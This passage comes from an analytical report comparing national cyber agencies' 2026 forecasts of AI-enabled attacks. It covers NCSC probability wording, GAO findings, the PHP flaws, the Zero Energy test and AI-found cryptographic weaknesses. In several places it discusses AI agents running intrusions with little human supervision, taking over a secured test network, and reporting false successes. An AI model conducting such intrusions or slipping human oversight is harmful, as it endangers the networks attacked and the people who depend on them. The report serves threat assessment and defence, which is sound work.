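The evidence therefore supports Amazon's advice more than Lambert's original optimism. Good basic security protects the organisations that have it, but more than 600 devices in the February campaign lacked it, and AI makes other poorly secured devices easier to find. By the end of September, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) had found that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Whether established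 defences contain the threat across a whole country depends more on how many organisations adopt them before being attacked than on how well they work.

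## October to December 2026: forecasts to 2028 and where each agency stands

In a June lecture, months before the agency's autumn publications, the head of Britain's NCSC, Richard Horne, forecast that by 2028 attackers would use AI to exploit known vulnerabilities in old technology on a large scale. Computer Weekly reported that hackers "will" do this by 2028, but RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* uses "will likely" and attributes the forecast to an NCSC assessment. The more cautious wording is probably right, and "likely" means a 55–75% chance on the official scale.

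### The Annual Review of 3 November

The NCSC published its Annual Review, *The State of the Cyber Nation*, on 3 November 2026. It forecast that by 2028 attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure, and that China, Russia and other states would "routinely use AI cyber to achieve their geopolitical goals" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *NCSC annual review*). It called both forecasts "highly likely", which means 80–90% on the official scale. The NCSC named China as the state best placed to use AI against critical infrastructure and thought it highly likely that China intended to. In 2024 it had referred only to "highly capable states".

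Horne also warned of a "real prospect" that within months incidents would increase more sharply than ever before, according to Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. "Real prospect" is not one of the seven official terms, so this warning has no definite probability.

The formal assessment, the NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, covers the same period to 2028. According to secondary accounts, the NCSC also considers it highly likely that people will still direct and check the work. If these accounts have the wording right, the NCSC's position had changed little since May 2025, when it wrote that skilled attackers would need to stay in the loop. A forecast that people will usually supervise AI still allows for some unsupervised attacks.

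The probability attached to the ransomware forecast changed between the Review and the headlines. The NCSC's press release, *Cyber chief* (2026), describes Britain as "facing" AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, and its headline gives no probability. ABC News' *UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure by 2028, official says* (2026) used "will" in the headline and "likely" in the summary. "By 2028" could mean the start or the end of that year, but the two years given in the release end in November 2028.

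The Review may not always use probability terms in their official sense. In the chapter *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC wrote that AI was "unlikely" to fundamentally change the goals of hostile actors. Officially, "unlikely" means a 25–35% chance, which seems far too high for a fundamental change in what spies and criminals want. The agency may have used the word in its everyday sense, and readers can't tell whether it did so elsewhere.

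### What would count as a correct forecast

The ransomware forecast depends on what "AI-powered malware" means. If it means malware that criminals wrote or improved with AI, the attacker whom Sophos caught in May 2026 had already come close to fulfilling the forecast. AI agents developed the tools and the attacker then deployed ransomware, so only the victim would have to be different. A stricter definition would require the malware to use a model while running, for example to choose its next step inside a network. The finished malware in another case that Sophos described contained no AI, so it would not qualify.

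The forecast is also fairly safe because a single attack, even a failed one, would fulfil it. Horne said in June that hostile states had made 200 attacks on critical infrastructure from January to May, and were behind three-quarters of all such attacks over the past year. If that share held for the five months, other attackers made roughly 67 attacks, or 13 a month. At that rate, they would make about 320 in two years. Each of the 320 would need only a 0.5–0.7% chance of being an AI-powered ransomware attack for the chance of at least one to reach 80–90%.

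This calculation assumes that the attacks are independent and that their number stays constant, and the NCSC presumably reached its judgement another way. But the calculation shows that someone could accept the forecast and still think AI-powered ransomware will remain rare.

The word "routinely" causes a similar problem in the forecast about states. Dozens of state-linked hacking operations used Google's Gemini in 2023 and 2024, so if research and translation count, many states were using AI routinely before the NCSC made its forecast. The forecast is bolder if it means that AI will do much of the hacking itself, as in the Chinese campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025.

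### Comparison with the forecast to 2027

The table compares the NCSC's May 2025 assessment with what it said in 2026. Most of the right-hand column comes from the Annual Review.

| Subject | May 2025, looking to 2027 | 2026, looking to 2028 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall effect | Almost certain: parts of an intrusion become more effective and efficient | Highly likely: attackers gain speed, scale and efficiency |
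| Known vulnerabilities | Almost certain: attackers get better at exploiting them | Likely: attackers exploit them at scale in old technology (June lecture) |
| Zero-days | Highly likely: AI helps skilled attackers who can fine-tune or build models | AI is more likely to extend existing methods than to find new flaws |
| States | Only highly capable ones use AI's full potential in the near term | Highly likely: China, Russia and others use AI routinely |
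| Critical systems | Realistic possibility: they become more vulnerable to advanced attackers | Highly likely: AI-powered malware features in a ransomware attack |
| Fully automated advanced attacks | Unlikely; skilled people stay in the loop | By secondary accounts, people highly likely still direct and check the work |
| Defence | Almost certain: a divide opens between systems that keep pace and those that do not | Defenders keep a "structural advantage" if they use it |

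The probability seems to fall in the first two rows, although models had become far better at hacking in the meantime. The later forecast in the second row should have a lower probability because it is more specific. In 2025 the NCSC forecast that attackers' abilities would improve, while the June lecture was about attackers using those abilities at scale against a particular kind of target. The fall in the first row is harder to explain, but the Review also called it "almost certain" that AI would act as a force multiplier, so the NCSC had probably not become less confident.

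The rows on critical systems show a smaller change than their wording suggests. Infrastructure could suffer one ransomware attack that used AI without becoming more vulnerable overall. The forecasts also concern different attackers, since the 2025 one was about advanced attackers and ransomware is mainly the work of criminals.

The most surprising change is in the forecast for zero-days. In 2025 the NCSC expected the most significant AI development to come from finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits for them. Models then improved at both faster than AISI's trend lines implied. Yet AsiaOne's *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* (2026) reports that, according to the Review, AI is more likely to enhance and scale existing techniques than to find "brand new vulnerabilities".

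This is a reasonable forecast of what attackers will do, because they can still get into many networks through old weaknesses. But it would be a poor description of what AI can do, since by November companies had spent months using models to find large numbers of new flaws.

### Why old weaknesses dominate the forecast

Horne said the danger had grown because others could now find and exploit weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for too long, "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us". He blamed decades of "tech on the cheap", such as running systems their makers no longer support and putting off upgrades.

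The agency's incident figures support this. According to Constantin, the agency received 1,831 reports of attacks between September 2025 and August 2026, gave support in 337 cases and rated 80 as nationally significant. In large organisations, 88% of incidents started with an attack on an internet-facing application, phishing, misuse of a valid account, or an attack on a remote access service. Some of the attacks on applications and remote services could have involved zero-days, but the NCSC wrote that even state-linked hackers often used flaws that already had patches.

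These figures are weak evidence about the most capable models. The reporting year ended in August, and the NCSC usually sees how an attacker got in but not whether AI helped choose the route.

Officials pointed to the number of patches as evidence that AI was already changing security. Horne said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update and that the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had patched more than a thousand in a month. The Linux figure can mislead because, since 2024, the kernel's developers have given a public vulnerability number to almost any bug fix that might affect security, and many of those bugs would be useless to an attacker.

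Martin reported that experts had seen no matching rise in exploitation when the Review came out. Three weeks later, on 24 November, the NCSC described a "marked rise" in AI-driven attacks since September. Both statements can be right, because a criminal who uses AI for an attack that would have happened anyway adds to the number of AI-driven attacks but not to the total number of attacks. The NCSC may also have received new information in those three weeks.

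### The PHP flaws

The week before the Review appeared, governments and companies rushed to install security updates for PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of the world's websites. Researchers had used AI to find two critical flaws in it. According to AsiaOne, the flaws could let an attacker reach a site without logging in and, in theory, control its web server remotely.

For ordinary organisations, this was probably among the most serious AI discoveries made public in 2026, because so many of them depend on PHP. The 70% figure is an upper limit on exposure, since whether a site was vulnerable would depend on which version it ran and how its owner had configured it.

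The discovery does not contradict the NCSC's judgement about new vulnerabilities, since its known consequence was a rush to patch, not a wave of attacks. But it shows how that judgement could give false comfort. Once the flaws became public, they were known vulnerabilities in internet-facing software, which attackers already look for. Attackers who never search for zero-days can therefore benefit from AI that does, if defenders publish its findings faster than website owners install the updates.

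More flaws become public, attackers use familiar methods against them, and the organisations slowest to respond suffer. This may be the best way to reconcile the NCSC's emphasis on old methods with AI's improvement at finding flaws.

### Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

The NCSC gave two answers to this question within six weeks. In September Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, argued that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers. Martin reported that Chismon had concluded AI-enabled attacks would probably grow while automated defences struggled to keep pace. In November the NCSC wrote in the Review that "the structural advantage will remain with defenders".

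Its reason was that defenders control the network. They own or operate it, so they can install sensors, change how it works and decide what counts as acceptable behaviour. An attacker has to work all of this out from outside, and one unusual action can raise an alarm.

Chismon argues that attackers can put AI to work faster than defenders can. An attacker whose agent crashes a stranger's server loses very little and can try elsewhere. A defender's agent that wrongly shuts down a hospital's booking system causes real harm, so a responsible hospital would test the agent for months and might require a person to approve its actions. Defenders could therefore have the stronger position and still fall behind for several years. The NCSC partly conceded this in the Review, writing that the advantage "is not a given" and would require investment and disciplined adoption.

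Martin reports that the British government is putting £70 million into a centre that will use AI to look for vulnerabilities across critical infrastructure and the wider economy. Another £60 million will pay for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of defensive AI agents. This phase will concentrate on detecting and blocking attacks. The NCSC will supply the platform and threat intelligence, and security companies and open-source developers will build the agents.

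These plans also suggest that by the end of 2026 the NCSC thought autonomous AI agents were reliable enough to complete long tasks, since it planned to build a national defence around them. The plans are only indirect evidence of what the agency expected from attackers, because blocking an attack on a familiar network is easier than breaking into an unfamiliar one.

### The American auditor's finding

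In November the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026). Its list of emerging trends included attackers' use of AI agents to complete "multiple stages of an attack" with little human help. GAO addressed autonomy in real attacks more directly than the Five Eyes agencies had in their joint statement in June.

GAO, which is not an intelligence or cyber agency, reviewed research and official documents, interviewed people in government, universities and industry, and held a multi-day meeting of experts. These methods are good for finding out what specialists believe, but they do not produce new evidence about attackers.

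The two incidents in GAO's summary come from industry reports, and neither is a good example of the trend. In the malware laboratory that Sophos described, the agents worked in test environments, and in the February campaign against FortiGate devices, a person ran the tools. GAO wrote that the FortiGate attacker had compromised "several" devices, while Amazon, which investigated the campaign, counted more than 600. The Chinese campaign of 2025 or the breach of Hugging Face would have supported the finding better.

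"Multiple stages" is also a weaker claim than "all stages". An AI that scans a network, breaks into one server and collects its passwords has completed several stages, even if a person does the rest. GAO's finding therefore does not conflict with the reported British view that people will still direct and check the work. GAO did not say when it expected more autonomy or which attackers would have it.

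Experts also told GAO that there were no widely accepted criteria for evaluating what generative AI can do in attack or defence. Without such criteria, two governments can test the same model and reach different conclusions because one used a harder test network or allowed more computing time.

GAO also listed 16 policy options. One would require human authorisation before an AI system takes a consequential security action, and another would restrict autonomous AI in important functions until it was certified. These are sensible precautions against a faulty defensive agent, but they would also slow defenders down in the way that worried Chismon, since attackers would not follow them.

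### The December warning of a "major step change"

The NCSC changed its tone on 1 December because two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range at the time. Peter Haigh wrote in a blog post of "a major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability". Four weeks earlier, Horne had stressed that AI had not invented new ways to attack.

KBY Technologies quotes the NCSC as calling the result "a significant step up in cyber capability". The agency told organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and to install patches within hours. According to fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*, none of the advice was new, but the NCSC wanted organisations to act on it faster. Australia was already recommending daily updates in April.

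The NCSC also said that a risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date. The Five Eyes agencies had been less specific in their statement, writing only that assumptions could become outdated in months. The NCSC's own forecast that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely dates from May 2025, so by the same reasoning it also needed review.

The post is a call to action about what models can do, while the November forecasts are about what attackers will do by 2028, so the post does not replace them. The two headline forecasts were already at 80–90%, and a test on a simulated network gives little reason to change them. Criminals did not need a model that good to use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack.

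The Zero Energy result matters more for the expectation that people will still direct and check the work. That expectation rested partly on models losing track of long operations and reporting false successes. The two models in AISI's test no longer had this problem badly enough to fail. Attackers might still keep people involved to choose targets, avoid provoking a government or negotiate a ransom, but a particular group could choose not to.

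Zero Energy followed many recommended security practices, and the models still got through. This also weakens the most reassuring implication of Horne's November message, that if tolerated weaknesses are the main problem, an organisation that fixes them should be fairly safe. A well-defended real network would have been harder to break into, because AISI's network had no security team. Still, configuring systems well and updating them promptly may no longer be enough without people or software that can notice an attacker and respond.

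### The cryptographic discoveries

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that each had separately used AI to find mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They made the discoveries while testing unreleased models and told the US government first. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They saw no immediate threat to the public and said that the newer US standards for resisting quantum computers were unaffected.

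The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that the NCSC confirmed the discovery as new and valid. It concerned algorithms in current use, but the NCSC saw no immediate threat. On 2 December the NSA had urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the newer standards.

These weaknesses were not zero-days, although nobody had known about them and there was no quick fix. A zero-day is a mistake in a particular piece of software. Heartbleed, a famous flaw from 2014, was a mistake in OpenSSL, a program that many websites used for encryption. The encryption method itself was sound, and OpenSSL's developers removed the flaw with an update. Websites that used other programs were not affected.

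A weakness in an algorithm is in its mathematics, so it affects every program that uses the algorithm correctly. No single vendor can patch it, and everyone has to move to a different algorithm. Such changes usually take years because two computers that communicate must both support the new algorithm. Changing the algorithm also does not protect messages that someone has already recorded and can decrypt later.

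Such weaknesses may not help anyone break into a network. Some only reduce the computing needed to break a code from an impossible amount to one that is still impractical. The December discoveries are therefore not evidence for or against the agencies' forecasts about zero-days, but they do fit the NCSC's May 2025 warning that "technical surprise is likely".

### The agencies' positions

The table below sets out the agencies' positions by date. Several statements are older than the models that changed British and Australian thinking. Canada's assessment and ENISA's survey came out before Claude Mythos Preview, and the French and German statements from the spring came before the Zero Energy result, so those agencies may since have changed their minds. A dash means the statements listed in that row do not cover the question.

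The Five Eyes statement of 22 June appears in the American row, but the British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand agencies also signed it.

| Agency and dates | Seen in real attacks? | Possible in tests? | By when? | By whom? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **UK: NCSC**, November and December 2026 | "Marked rise" in AI-driven attacks since September, using no new weaknesses | Yes, the best models took over a well-secured test network | By 2028, highly likely: routine use by states, and AI-powered malware in ransomware against infrastructure | China, Russia and other states; ransomware attackers |
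| **France: ANSSI**, February to May 2026 | No proven use of an AI-discovered zero-day; had not itself identified AI running every stage | AI increasingly able to find and exploit flaws, but people still run the attack | Full or nearly full automation plausible in the short or medium term | The most mature attackers |
| **Germany: BSI**, April 2024 and April 2026 | In 2024, knew of no tool that automated every step to getting inside | In 2024, no AI that found and exploited zero-days by itself | In 2026, expected upheavals in vulnerabilities, without a date | – |
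| **EU: ENISA**, October 2025 | AI mostly improves existing operations; no judgement on AI-run intrusions or zero-days | – | – | – |
| **US: NSA and CISA**, June 2026 | Adversaries already use AI to work faster; no cases given | – | Months, for models to exceed industry expectations | AI lowers barriers for malicious actors in general |
| **Canada: Canadian Centre for Cyber Security**, October 2024 | – | – | Within two years, almost certain: attempts to misuse AI in new ways, including automating parts of an attack | Technically skilled attackers |
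| **Australia: Australian Signals Directorate**, April and August 2026 | – | Yes, an end-to-end intrusion, on a network without defenders | Boards should prepare for agentic attacks; no date | "No longer safe" to assume attackers are many months behind |
| **New Zealand: NCSC**, June 2026 | Attackers increasingly use AI to discover and exploit flaws; no case given | – | – | – |
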